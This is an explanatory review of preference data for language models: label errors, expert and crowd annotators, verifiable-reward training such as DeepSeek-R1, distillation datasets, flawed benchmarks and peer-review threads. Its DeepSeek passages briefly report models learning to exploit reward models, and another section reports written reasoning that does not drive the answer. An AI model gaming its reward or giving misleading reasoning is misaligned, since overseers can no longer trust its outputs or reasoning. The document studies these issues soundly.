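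Yeh and colleagues had three annotators judge 160 of the pairs and explain their choices. Where all eight reward models and most of the annotators disagreed with the original label, they found that 64% of the labels were plain mistakes. In one pair where all eight reward models disagreed with the label, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The original worker chose an answer that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a dog bed and toys. But this group comes from only 7% of the dataset, so plain mistakes of this kind can make up no more than about 5% of HH-RLHF.

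If most disputed labels were mistakes, reversing them should improve a model at least as much as deleting them. *Clean First, Align Later* tried both on four datasets. Its authors flagged a pair when most of a committee of six reward models disputed the label, trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on the cleaned data, and scored the results with another reward model:

| Dataset | No cleaning | Disputed pairs deleted | Disputed labels reversed |
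|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Deleting the disputed pairs helped on every dataset, while reversing their labels helped only on HH-RLHF. For HH-RLHF labels that all six reward models disputed, reversal worked better than deletion (6.84 compared with 6.28). This fits the evidence that unanimously disputed labels in HH-RLHF are often mistakes. In the other datasets, many disputed pairs were probably close calls or matters of taste, for which the opposite label is no better. The reward model that scored the results may give high scores to the same kinds of answers as the committee, so people might see smaller gains from deletion than the scores suggest.

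### Trained and general readers of fiction

In both of these studies, AI researchers or their annotators checked the crowd's judgements. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) instead compared crowd workers with specialists in creative writing. The specialists were 28 writers, nearly all of them students or graduates of leading American master's programmes in the subject. The crowd workers were 516 general readers recruited through Prolific, all college graduates from the United States or Britain.

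The trained writers each received \$75 to write an excerpt of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. They had no time limit. Their instructions contained 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and an outline of what should happen. The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were strong models in 2024 but are now several generations old. Readers then saw a human excerpt beside an AI one, without knowing who or what wrote each, and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they also saw the original author's passage and chose the excerpt closer to its style.

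In the second half of the study, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained each copy to write the passages from the descriptions. They left the original passages on which the test excerpts were based out of the training data.

The results are odds ratios, which divide the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. A ratio of 1 means no preference. Because choosing one excerpt means rejecting the other, the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds and makes preferences look stronger than they are. Someone who picks AI text 58% of the time has odds of 0.58/0.42, or 1.38, and an odds ratio of about 1.9. The table gives the approximate share of AI choices in brackets. Kappa measures agreement between raters, corrected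 for chance, where 0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Test | Trained readers: odds ratio | Trained readers: kappa | General readers: odds ratio | General readers: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, style | 0.16 (29%) | 0.58 | 1.06 (51%) | 0.10 |
| Prompted AI, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 0.41 | 1.82 (57%) | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned AI, style | 8.16 (74%) | 0.54 | 16.65 (80%) | 0.26 |
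| Fine-tuned AI, quality | 1.87 (58%) | 0.67 | 5.42 (70%) | 0.12 |

With prompted text, general readers and trained readers disagreed about which writing was better. General readers chose the AI text 57% of the time. Carelessness can't explain this, since in Cai and Li's formula it can only move choices as far as 50%. The general readers' preference was weak, and two of them agreed little more often than chance, but it would become clearer in a large dataset. If the chance of choosing the AI text were 57% for every pair of texts, a majority of 19 such readers would favour it about 74% of the time, and a majority of a thousand nearly always would. Buying more of these labels would make a reward model more confident in a preference that trained readers reject.

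Part of the disagreement was about clichés. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, identified 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written. The higher an excerpt's AI-likelihood score, the less the trained readers liked the writing, and cliché density accounted for about a sixth of this effect. The general readers didn't penalise excerpts with high scores. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analysed the explanations that the 28 trained readers and 131 general readers gave for their choices. General readers mostly wrote about flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow, while trained readers discussed narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax.

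Fine-tuning removed most of the machine-like features. Pangram identified only 3% of the fine-tuned excerpts as AI-written, and both groups now preferred the AI writing, though the trained readers preferred it by a smaller margin. The researchers trained the models on professional authors' books rather than on comparisons of outputs. This is some evidence that better examples can fix a fault that crowd preferences would reinforce, at least when the goal is to imitate a particular author. However, the two halves of the study used different authors and models, so fine-tuning may not account for the whole change.

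The 28 trained readers also wrote the human excerpts. They never judged their own work, but they may have liked their colleagues' excerpts partly because they had learned to write in similar programmes. Loyalty to human writing can't fully explain their judgements, though, since they preferred the fine-tuned AI text when they didn't know its source. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a blind 2026 quiz in *The New York Times*, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages, close to the general readers' 57%.

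### When low agreement means different tastes

A low kappa can have different causes. If ten readers toss a coin for every pair of stories, kappa will be close to zero. It will also be close to zero if five readers always choose the lyrical story and five always choose the plain one, even though these readers have clear and stable preferences and the coin-tossers' labels are worthless. A researcher could distinguish the two groups by showing them the same pairs a month later, since the readers with real preferences would repeat their choices.

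Chakrabarty and colleagues expected low agreement among the general readers because literary taste varies. They asked every reader for a short explanation, removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, and flagged explanations that contradicted the reader's choice. These checks make guessing less likely but don't rule it out.

Annotators also often disagree about ordinary questions. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), where annotators could prefer one response or call the two equal, one annotator's choice matched the label derived from other annotators' choices in 62.7% of cases. GPT-3.5, an old and fairly weak model, matched the human label nearly as often (60.5%), which suggests that much of the disagreement between annotators does not come from differences in skill.

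Raters' backgrounds explain some of the differences. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses for toxicity, helpfulness, stereotypical bias, sensitivity and emotional awareness. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did, and conservatives rated them about 27% higher on this measure than liberals did. People aged 51 to 60 found the responses about 41% less helpful than the youngest adults did. These percentages come from a statistical model of ratings on a five-point scale that also adjusts for the other characteristics, so average ratings did not necessarily differ by that much.

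All the prompts had some connection to gender, and a model without safety training wrote the responses, which would tend to increase disagreement. The raters differed on 85% of the items, but this includes items where they differed by only one point. If three raters each answered 4 with a probability of 60%, and 3 or 5 with a probability of 20% each, they would broadly agree, but their ratings would still differ on 77% of items.

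People within each group also disagreed a good deal. On toxicity, agreement ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Hiring equal numbers of men and women would therefore balance the average difference between them but miss most of the variation in judgements. Individual participants sometimes had mixed views of the same response. They judged 21% of the responses they called emotionally aware to be toxic as well, and a choice between two answers cannot record that.

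Majority voting can make a divided group look unanimous. If six people in ten prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one and the developer keeps all ten labels, the Bradley-Terry model fits a 60% preference, or a reward gap of 0.41. If the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training pushes the predicted preference towards 100%. Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven models with DPO and found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Some of this benefit may come from having more data, since majority voting merges 5,475 ratings into at most 1,761.

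The researchers also trained models on each group's ratings separately. Models trained on ratings from liberal, White and female participants scored 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points better than those trained on ratings from conservative, Black and male participants, respectively. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, after the researchers had found 85% agreement between its scores and human experts' judgements. The results may therefore show which groups' judgements are closest to GPT-4o-mini's, and they don't establish that any group judges better. A different evaluator might have favoured different groups.

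Huang, Zong and colleagues, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, treat disagreement more as a sign that labels may be unreliable. They object that DPO learns in the same way from pairs that divided annotators as from pairs on which everyone agreed, so the model fits inconsistent labels. They propose a method that accounts for reliability. This makes sense for comparing proofs, but when annotators compare jokes, learning less from divided pairs could limit the model to humour that nobody objects to.

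### Which questions expertise can settle

A mathematician who says a proof is invalid can point to the step that fails, and anyone with enough training can check it. If nine crowd workers like the proof and one mathematician finds a false step, the proof is still invalid. More expertise improves judgements like this because these questions have correct answers. The same is true of whether two drugs interact dangerously, or whether a program deletes the wrong file.

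Suppose someone has just lost a job and gets two replies with the same sound advice, one brisk and one more sympathetic. Which is kinder depends largely on the reader. A psychologist might know how most people react, but the person who asked knows whether the reply helped. Cai and Li make this point about users in general, calling them the best experts on the responses to their own prompts. Users are less reliable judges of answers to factual questions, however, because they often ask about things they don't know.

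Literary quality falls between the two. The trained readers agreed with each other much more than the general readers did, and could explain their choices in detail, so they were responding to something real in the text. But others did not have to accept their standard. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers, who learned that they had preferred AI excerpts. Many then lost confidence in their judgement, and some questioned their criteria for good writing. Learning that a machine had written a valid proof would not give a mathematician the same reason to doubt the proof.

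Many requests combine these kinds of question. A reply about a frightening diagnosis, for example, should be accurate without being cruel. If an annotator marks only which reply is better overall, the label mixes a medical judgement with a judgement of tone. A developer could ask doctors to check the facts and patients to judge the tone. Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that a single group of crowd workers judging both would struggle to keep them separate. Even specialists would sometimes disagree about the facts, as NVIDIA found with HelpSteer3-Preference.

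Specialists and crowd workers may also unintentionally reward different styles. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) introduces a toolkit for finding such patterns. A language model marks which of two responses shows more of a trait, such as friendliness, and the toolkit compares these marks with the annotators' choices. The researchers applied it to three collections of human feedback: Chatbot Arena votes; MultiPref, in which several annotators judged the same responses; and PRISM, whose participants came from many backgrounds.

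Findeis reports in his thesis that expert, non-expert and AI annotators encourage different traits. Replacing crowd workers with specialists could change a model's manner as well as its accuracy, and users may not like the manner that specialists prefer. He warns that the link between traits and annotators' choices is only a correlation. Experts who choose longer answers, for example, may want the extra facts rather than the length. The same annotators may also encourage different traits on different tasks, so a dataset of coding questions would not show what its experts like in a poem.

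### Crowd workers who ask a language model

All these comparisons assume that the crowd worker does the judging. A worker can instead paste both responses into a chatbot and copy its choice, which saves time on a task that pays by the piece. To guard against this, Chakrabarty and colleagues ran every reader's written explanation through Pangram, an AI-text detector, and excluded anyone who had used AI to write it. They cite Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, who found in 2023 that crowd workers widely used language models for writing tasks. Chatbots have improved greatly since then, which has probably increased the temptation, but recruitment sites have also had time to respond, so today's rate could be higher or lower.

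Besides being dishonest, copying answers from a chatbot can turn workers' independent mistakes into shared ones. Suppose two of the five judges who are each right 70% of the time start copying from the same chatbot, which is also right 70% of the time. Their votes now always match, and the accuracy of the majority falls from 84% to 78%. If all five copy from it, accuracy falls to 70%, no better than a single judge. Agreement between the workers also rises, so a check that rewards agreement would favour those who cheat.

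Undisclosed use of models to label data also makes comparisons between human and synthetic feedback unreliable. If a model produced many of the supposedly human labels, a student model trained on them should perform much like one trained on AI labels, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that human judgement adds nothing. Disclosed use, as in the Skywork project, doesn't cause this problem.

Chatbot use is hard to detect when workers only click on the answer they prefer. Pangram can check a written explanation, but a worker could take the choice from a chatbot and write the explanation themselves. Pangram also missed 97% of the excerpts from fine-tuned models in the same study, so it may miss text from a model trained to write less like a machine. Past approval ratings are a weak safeguard too, since a worker who submits a good chatbot's answers may have an excellent record. The problem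 is smaller for older datasets such as HH-RLHF, which Bai and colleagues published about seven months before ChatGPT's release, when few of their workers could have had a capable chatbot to ask.

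## Does progress in reasoning depend on human feedback?

The largest recent gains in mathematics and programming came from training with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answers and nobody judges the reasoning. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that feedback data limits reasoning research, because crowd workers' labels can hardly have held back a model that never learned from them.

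*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes such training in detail. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, started with a pretrained model of 671 billion parameters and skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked answers. The resulting model, R1-Zero, solved 77.9% of the problems in AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, up from 15.6% before this training. Taking the most common of its 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%, far above that of the average human competitor.

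### One step of training

At each step, the model writes 16 solutions to each of 32 questions. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives the solution a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For coding tasks, the program runs the code against a set of tests. DeepSeek also rewards the model for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places, so the program can find the answer.

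The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each solution with the other attempts at the same question. It gives solution $i$ an "advantage" of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

where $r_i$ is the solution's reward and std is the standard deviation. Suppose that 4 of the 16 solutions are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct solutions more probable and those of the incorrect ones less probable. If only one solution is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has more influence than a common one. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

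A limit on the size of each update and a small KL penalty for diverging from a reference model keep training stable. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the model could move far from its starting point over about 10,000 steps. Its solutions grew much longer, and it rechecked its work more often without being shown how. Human-written solutions usually leave out checks and second thoughts, and DeepSeek suspected that imitating them would hold the model back. DeepSeek also avoided learned reward models at this stage because models learn to exploit them in long training runs.

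People still contributed a great deal to the training, but almost none of it was human feedback in the sense of people judging the model's outputs. DeepSeek used about 80,000 reasoning questions with known answers or tests, many of them written by people. About 7,700 programming problems had no public tests, so another model wrote candidate tests, and DeepSeek kept those that accepted correct submissions and rejected faulty ones. The pretraining data also contained a lot of mathematics and code, including some web pages with answers by OpenAI's models.

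### What human style added

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek hired annotators to rewrite some of its solutions in a more natural, conversational style. A model rewrote thousands more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek started again from the pretrained model, trained it on these examples, and then added further stages to make the released model, R1:

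| Training so far | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable rewards alone (R1-Zero) | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| Restyled examples alone | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Then verifiable rewards | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Then supervised training on reasoning and general tasks | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| Then verifiable and preference rewards (R1) | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

AlpacaEval and ArenaHard use a model judge to estimate which answers people would like. R1's extra training raised its scores on both far above R1-Zero's but left it about as good at AIME. Even the preference rewards for helpfulness were synthetic, since they came from a reward model trained on 66,000 pairs judged by an earlier DeepSeek model. Some of the final gain may therefore reflect agreement between model judges.

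Training with verifiable rewards is now standard. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the dominant way to train reasoning models after pretraining, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as central to the systems of 2024 to 2026. Current research concerns its weaknesses, including problems that a model never solves and reasoning that doesn't support the answer.

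### Correct answers without sound reasoning

A program that checks only the answer also rewards lucky guesses. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses will get about 4 of 16 attempts right, and training then reinforces whatever reasoning preceded those correct guesses. This luck should mostly cancel out over many questions, but a model can still be rewarded when its written reasoning didn't lead to its answer.

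*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) evaluates a model's reasoning in two ways. The first is to cut the reasoning short at different points and see how much the model's predicted answer changes. If the model would give the same answer after the first sentence as after the last, most of the reasoning made no difference. The second is to show the reasoning to another model and ask which answer it supports. The researchers conclude that rewarding correct answers does not ensure good results on either measure, and they experiment with rewarding both directly. This matters most to people who hope to supervise a model by reading its reasoning.

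Human feedback on reasoning steps has helped, at least for choosing between solutions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had annotators mark the steps of a model's solutions to competition math problems as right, wrong or neutral, and released the 800,000 labels as PRM800K. A reward model trained on step labels then chose one of 1,860 solutions to each test problem. Its choice was correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote.

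Researchers soon found cheaper ways to label steps than human annotation. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) has a model finish a solution several times from a given step. If six of eight continuations reach the known answer, the step scores 0.75. This method still needs an answer key. Human step labels remain useful for testing, and experts marked the first error in each solution for *ProcessBench* (2024). DeepSeek used no step-level reward model for its reasoning tasks, and R1-Zero still improved greatly.

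### Learning from another model's solutions

Reinforcement learning on a very large model is expensive, but anyone with a few graphics processors can train a small model to imitate a large one's written reasoning. Researchers call this training distillation and the written reasoning "traces". Sun and colleagues cite two datasets of traces in their complaint. DeepSeek-R1 wrote most of the reasoning in both datasets, and many of the questions came from people.

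Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-1 Release* (2025) describes a set of two million traces that volunteers generated with donated computing power. The way of checking a trace depended on the task:

| Task | Questions | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 777,000 | A program compares the answer with the known one |
| Science and technical questions from Stack Exchange | 313,000 | A model compares the response with the most upvoted human answer |
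| Programming contests | 144,000 | Tests |
| Changes to real software | 70,000 | A model compares the code with the programmer's actual change |
| Predicting a program's output | 61,000 | Exact match |

For 28% of the questions, verification therefore meant having a language model judge the answer. For the Stack Exchange questions, crowd-sourced votes also determined which answer counted as correct. Prime Intellect kept about 900,000 traces that passed. It reports that a 7-billion-parameter student model trained on the data clearly outperformed one trained on 114,000 examples from another project, except in Python programming contests. The announcement includes no scores, and the datasets differed in more than size.

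In *1.4 Million Open-Source Distilled Reasoning Dataset to Empower Large Language Model Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined 500,000 examples from existing datasets with 900,000 new responses from R1. They removed near-duplicates and discarded many of the easier questions. They used a program and a small language model to check mathematical answers, tests to check code, and a reward model and a language model to score responses to questions with no known answer. They describe this verification as rigorous in the abstract, but warn in the limitations section that nobody has rigorously verified the responses.

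A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the set nevertheless averaged 73.1% on four tests of mathematics, science and programming. DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size, trained on 800,000 examples, averaged 71.6%.

It isn't clear that checking the traces contributed much. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments, changing one step of building a dataset at a time. Each trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, usually on 31,600 examples. Having a GPT model verify the mathematical answers gave an average score of 40.0, while discarding answers at random gave 41.6. Perhaps a long solution with a wrong answer still contains many useful steps, or perhaps filtering removes the hardest questions.

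Synthetic questions did no worse than human-written ones. The best source of model-written mathematics questions led to a score of 58.8 on mathematics tests, compared with 58.5 for the best human-written source. The choice of teacher mattered more. Models trained on solutions from QwQ-32B, a relatively small reasoning model, scored 71.6 on mathematics, while those trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.8, although R1 was the stronger model overall. *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (2025) also found large differences between teachers when three models answered the same 1.89 million questions.

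These results are evidence against a general objection to training on synthetic data, but researchers could not use R1's traces to study how mathematicians persuade one another.

### A thousand chosen examples

Some researchers took the opposite approach and carefully selected very few examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose 1,000 questions with reasoning traces for their difficulty, variety and quality. They also used "budget forcing" to control how long the trained model reasons. When the model would otherwise stop, the software adds "Wait", and the model continues and sometimes corrects its mistakes.

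Models trained from the same Qwen2.5-32B family show how far 1,000 examples can go:

| Training data | Examples | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1,000 | 50% |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 57% |
| DeepSeek's distilled data | 800,000 | 72.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues' distilled data | 1.4 million | 72.7% |

Using 800 times as much data added about 23 points, or 16 with budget forcing. Quantity may not explain the whole gap, because the teacher models also differed, with a Gemini model writing the traces for the original s1. The last two scores are nearly equal, which suggests that more data of the same kind eventually stops helping on this test.

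LIMO (short for "less is more"), which also uses a hand-selected set of about a thousand examples, argues that a model that has already absorbed the relevant knowledge in pretraining needs only a few good demonstrations to use it. Zhao and colleagues included both s1 and LIMO among the sources for their larger set, so small selected sets and larger ones are not strict alternatives. When Guha and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on several datasets, their own set of 1.2 million examples did better than either small collection. Their results also improved steadily as they added examples. Careful selection evidently makes a small dataset effective, but more good data still improves results.

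### Does training add ability?

If a thousand examples can produce a capable reasoner, training may only bring out an ability the model already had. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. Ordinary accuracy is pass@1. A model that solves a problem only occasionally will have a low pass@1 but a high pass@k if $k$ is large.

Suppose a pretrained model solves one problem 5% of the time and another 1% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) has risen from 3% to 45%. But with 200 attempts at each problem, the original model's average chance of solving a problem at least once is 93%, while the trained model's is 50%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it solves fewer kinds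 of problem.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier study in which standard training with verifiable rewards often improved pass@1 but did not expand the set of problems that the model could solve in many attempts, and sometimes shrank it. One explanation is that GRPO learns nothing from problems on which all 16 attempts fail, and these are the problems just beyond the model's ability. The 2026 paper concludes that training needs outside structure before rewards become informative on these problems. A curriculum that begins with easier problems is one way to provide it.

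*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues the opposite, that training on simple skills can let a model combine them into solutions it could not produce before. The arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a billion attempts, so no realistic pass@k test would detect the ability. If training on short problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will solve the long one about 4% of the time.

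The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. In this example, the solution is new for all practical purposes, even though no single step is new to the model. In their survey of post-training, Zhao and colleagues (a different group from the one that made the distilled set) distinguish between making useful behaviour reachable and improving behaviour that a model can already reach. They think reinforcement learning usually does more of the second, but can do the first with stronger guidance.

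Neither answer makes human feedback essential. If training only brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, the limit comes from the pretraining text rather than from people's judgements of outputs. If training builds new abilities from simple ones, a program can check the outputs. Experts could still help by supplying worked solutions to problems the model fails on every attempt. Asking many experts which of two failed attempts was better would probably help less.

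### Where no program can check the answer

Automatic checking has gaps even in mathematics. DeepSeek left proofs out of its training questions because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct, and Prime Intellect removed them too. A program can check proofs written in a formal language, like AlphaProof's, but no formal language lets it check whether a research question is worth asking.

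Gains from checkable tasks also don't automatically carry over to other tasks. When DeepSeek added verifiable rewards after the restyled examples, the model's AIME score rose by 15 points, its AlpacaEval score rose by about 6 and its ArenaHard score fell by about 4. This is weak evidence, because AlpacaEval and ArenaHard measure how a model judge rates responses, not whether advice is wise, but it gives no reason to expect a model that is good at mathematics to become good at giving advice.

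DeepSeek found no dependable reward for tasks such as writing. A reward model could score the results, but with more training the language model learned to exploit it. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. For tasks without a reliable signal, it had people create examples for the model to imitate. This supports the complaint that feedback data limits research, because the developers had to stop when the feedback became untrustworthy, whether or not the model could have improved further. They didn't try expert deliberation, so this doesn't show that it would have let them continue.

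Most attempts to extend verifiable rewards to questions without an answer key use a substitute for the key. For its Stack Exchange questions, Prime Intellect uses a popular human answer, but a model first removed the questions that called for opinions, so the method avoids the hardest cases. *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) announced a successor with four million traces. According to Prime Intellect, it includes critiques and forum questions that only a reward model can score, because a narrow range of tasks would make the training data less diverse. Other developers score answers against expert-written rubrics.

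*SARL* (2026) calls the dependence on answer keys a "bottleneck of verifiability" and proposes rewarding the structure of a model's reasoning instead, without using a reference answer. This could teach useful habits, such as returning to an earlier step when a later one fails. But a reward for structure alone would not reveal a false premise in a well-structured argument.

How much a substitute can achieve depends on the kind of judgement:

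- In research, some predictions eventually come true or fail. A model that forecasts whether an experiment will replicate can learn from the result, but the result may take years, and nobody learns what the rejected projects would have found.
- In an argument, a program can check a quotation or a formal inference. It can't easily tell whether the writer has answered the best objection or a weak one.
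- In ethics, informed people may continue to disagree after hearing all the arguments. An answer key would then record one side's view as the truth.
- Someone deciding whether to leave a job to care for a parent can check the costs. A year later she can also report whether she regrets her choice, but not how the alternative would have turned out.

In all four areas, human judgement still has to supply part of the signal, and the reasons behind that judgement matter more than they do for an equation. Recorded expert deliberation is therefore most likely to help in these areas.

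### When the experts are wrong

Experts can also write the answer keys, and the best-known examples are two very difficult tests. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released one of them, Humanity's Last Exam, in 2025, with 2,500 questions from nearly a thousand specialists. Results on its multiple-choice questions also show that distillation has limits. Guha and colleagues compared eight small reasoning models, and none scored above 12.4%, while an ordinary Qwen model without such training scored 12.7%.

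Many of the exam's answers are doubtful. In 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for science, reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers. A later review by the exam's organisers found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers to the biology, chemistry and health questions it covered.

The organisers may have made this worse by accepting only questions that leading models had failed. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answers in the key, and a model solves 70% of the other 950. The filter keeps the 285 that the model failed, plus nearly all of the 50, because the model's answers rarely match the wrong ones in the key. The share of questions with wrong answers rises from 5% to about 15%. With a model that solves 90% of the other 950, it rises to about 34%,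 so the experts' mistakes make up more of the accepted questions as models improve.

FrontierMath, a set of original problems that the research institute Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, had similar trouble. When Epoch introduced the hardest tier, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch published a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected tier and then solved the last problem there that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between the best models.

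A wrong answer key in a test makes a good model look worse than it is. In training with verifiable rewards, the effect depends on the type of question. If the answer is a long number, probably none of the model's 16 attempts will match the wrong key, so the model learns nothing from the question. On a multiple-choice question, one attempt may well match the wrong key by chance. That attempt gets an advantage of 3.87, and training makes the 15 others less probable, including any that were right.

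## Can peer review serve as a record of expert deliberation?

An OpenReview thread contains much of what a preference pair leaves out. At ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews, a thread starts with a submitted paper. Three or more anonymous reviewers each write an assessment, score the paper overall and on qualities such as soundness and presentation, and rate their own confidence. The authors respond in a rebuttal, often with new experiments, and the reviewers can reply and change their scores. An area chair, who oversees the discussion, then weighs the arguments in a meta-review, and the conference accepts or rejects the paper.

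### One thread as training data

Suppose a paper claims that a new training method makes a small model better at long division. One reviewer gives it 4 out of 10 because the authors trained their model twice as long as the comparison model. The authors repeat the comparison with equal training, and the improvement shrinks from nine percentage points to six. The reviewer raises the score to 6. Another reviewer, who finds the method too close to earlier work, stays at 5. The area chair recommends acceptance because the authors answered the main objection with the new experiment.

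Researchers could make several training examples from this thread:

| Example | What the model receives | What it learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| A score with its reasons | The paper and the score of 4 | The objection about unequal training |
| An objection with its answer | The paper and the objection | The authors' reply |
| A score before and after the rebuttal | The paper, the review, the score of 4 and the reply | The new score of 6 |

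Reviews, authors' replies and score changes all have problems as training data. A reviewer may have disliked the paper for a reason that the review doesn't mention. A model that imitates the authors' reply may learn to report a six-point improvement from an experiment it never ran. And the reviewer may have raised the score because the other reviewers were more positive, not because the reply was convincing.

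The thread also leaves out how the reviewer read the paper and found the problem. *ProReviewer* (2026) uses a large language model to reconstruct steps that could have led to each human review. That makes the training data partly synthetic, and the reviewer may have reached the verdict in a different way.

Before-and-after scores are hard to collect because OpenReview overwrites the old score when a reviewer changes it. For *Paper Copilot*, Yang, Wei and Pei (2026) saved copies of ICLR threads while the discussions were still going on. In 2025, the overall rating changed for 54.8% of papers, but the scores for soundness, presentation, contribution and confidence changed in only about 10% to 13% of cases. If rebuttals mostly convinced reviewers that a method was sound, the soundness scores would probably have changed more often. Perhaps reviewers updated only the number that mattered most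 for the decision. Either way, a changed rating is weak evidence of what persuaded the reviewer.

### The archive and the datasets built from it

ICLR alone produced more than 36,000 review threads between 2017 and 2025, and it adds more every year. Sun and colleagues argue that models could learn how to do research from the papers and how to judge it from the reviews and replies. They also think the threads could help correct models' tendency to agree with whatever a user says, since good reviewers dispute weak claims and explain why. For alignment research, the threads record people with different priorities trying to reach a decision and sometimes changing their minds after a good answer.

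*Re²* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) contains 19,926 submissions, 70,668 review comments and 53,818 rebuttals from 24 conferences and 21 workshops. Zhang and colleagues sought the version of each paper that the reviewers had read. Many older datasets contain later versions. In the invented thread, a later version would already include the comparison with equal training, so a model trained on it would learn to criticize the paper for omitting an experiment it contains. Zhang and colleagues also turned the rebuttals into conversations, joining replies that authors had split to fit the site's length limit and removing messages that only reminded a reviewer to answer.

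*ReviewArena* describes a larger dataset, with 51,529 papers and 196,099 reviews from seven venues, including ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, as well as rebuttals, meta-reviews and decisions. It has more reviews than HH-RLHF has comparisons, and most of the reviews in Re² are between 300 and 1,100 tokens long. But nearly all of this text is about machine learning and related subjects.

### What models have learned from reviews

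*RBTACT* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses authors' replies to judge the reviews they received. A comment that led authors to change their paper was probably more useful than one they only argued against. Wu and colleagues matched 75,542 comments from ICLR 2024 with the replies that addressed them. GPT-5 sorted the replies into five categories, ranging from revisions already made, through plans and vague promises, to a defence or a change of subject.

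They then made preference pairs from comments on the same aspect of the same paper, with the comment that led to more revision as the winner. In the invented thread, the objection about unequal training would beat a request for another experiment that the authors declined to run. Wu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate reviewers' comments, then used DPO on 21,822 of these pairs. Three annotators with reviewing experience rated the resulting model, RbtAct, and others on 50 papers, using a scale from 1 to 5:

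| Model | Actionability | Specificity | Groundedness | Relevance | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama after imitation only | 3.28 | 4.01 | 4.16 | 4.70 | 4.24 |
| RbtAct | 3.46 | 4.08 | 4.30 | 4.76 | 4.26 |
| GPT-5-chat | 3.38 | 4.04 | 4.35 | 4.98 | 4.47 |

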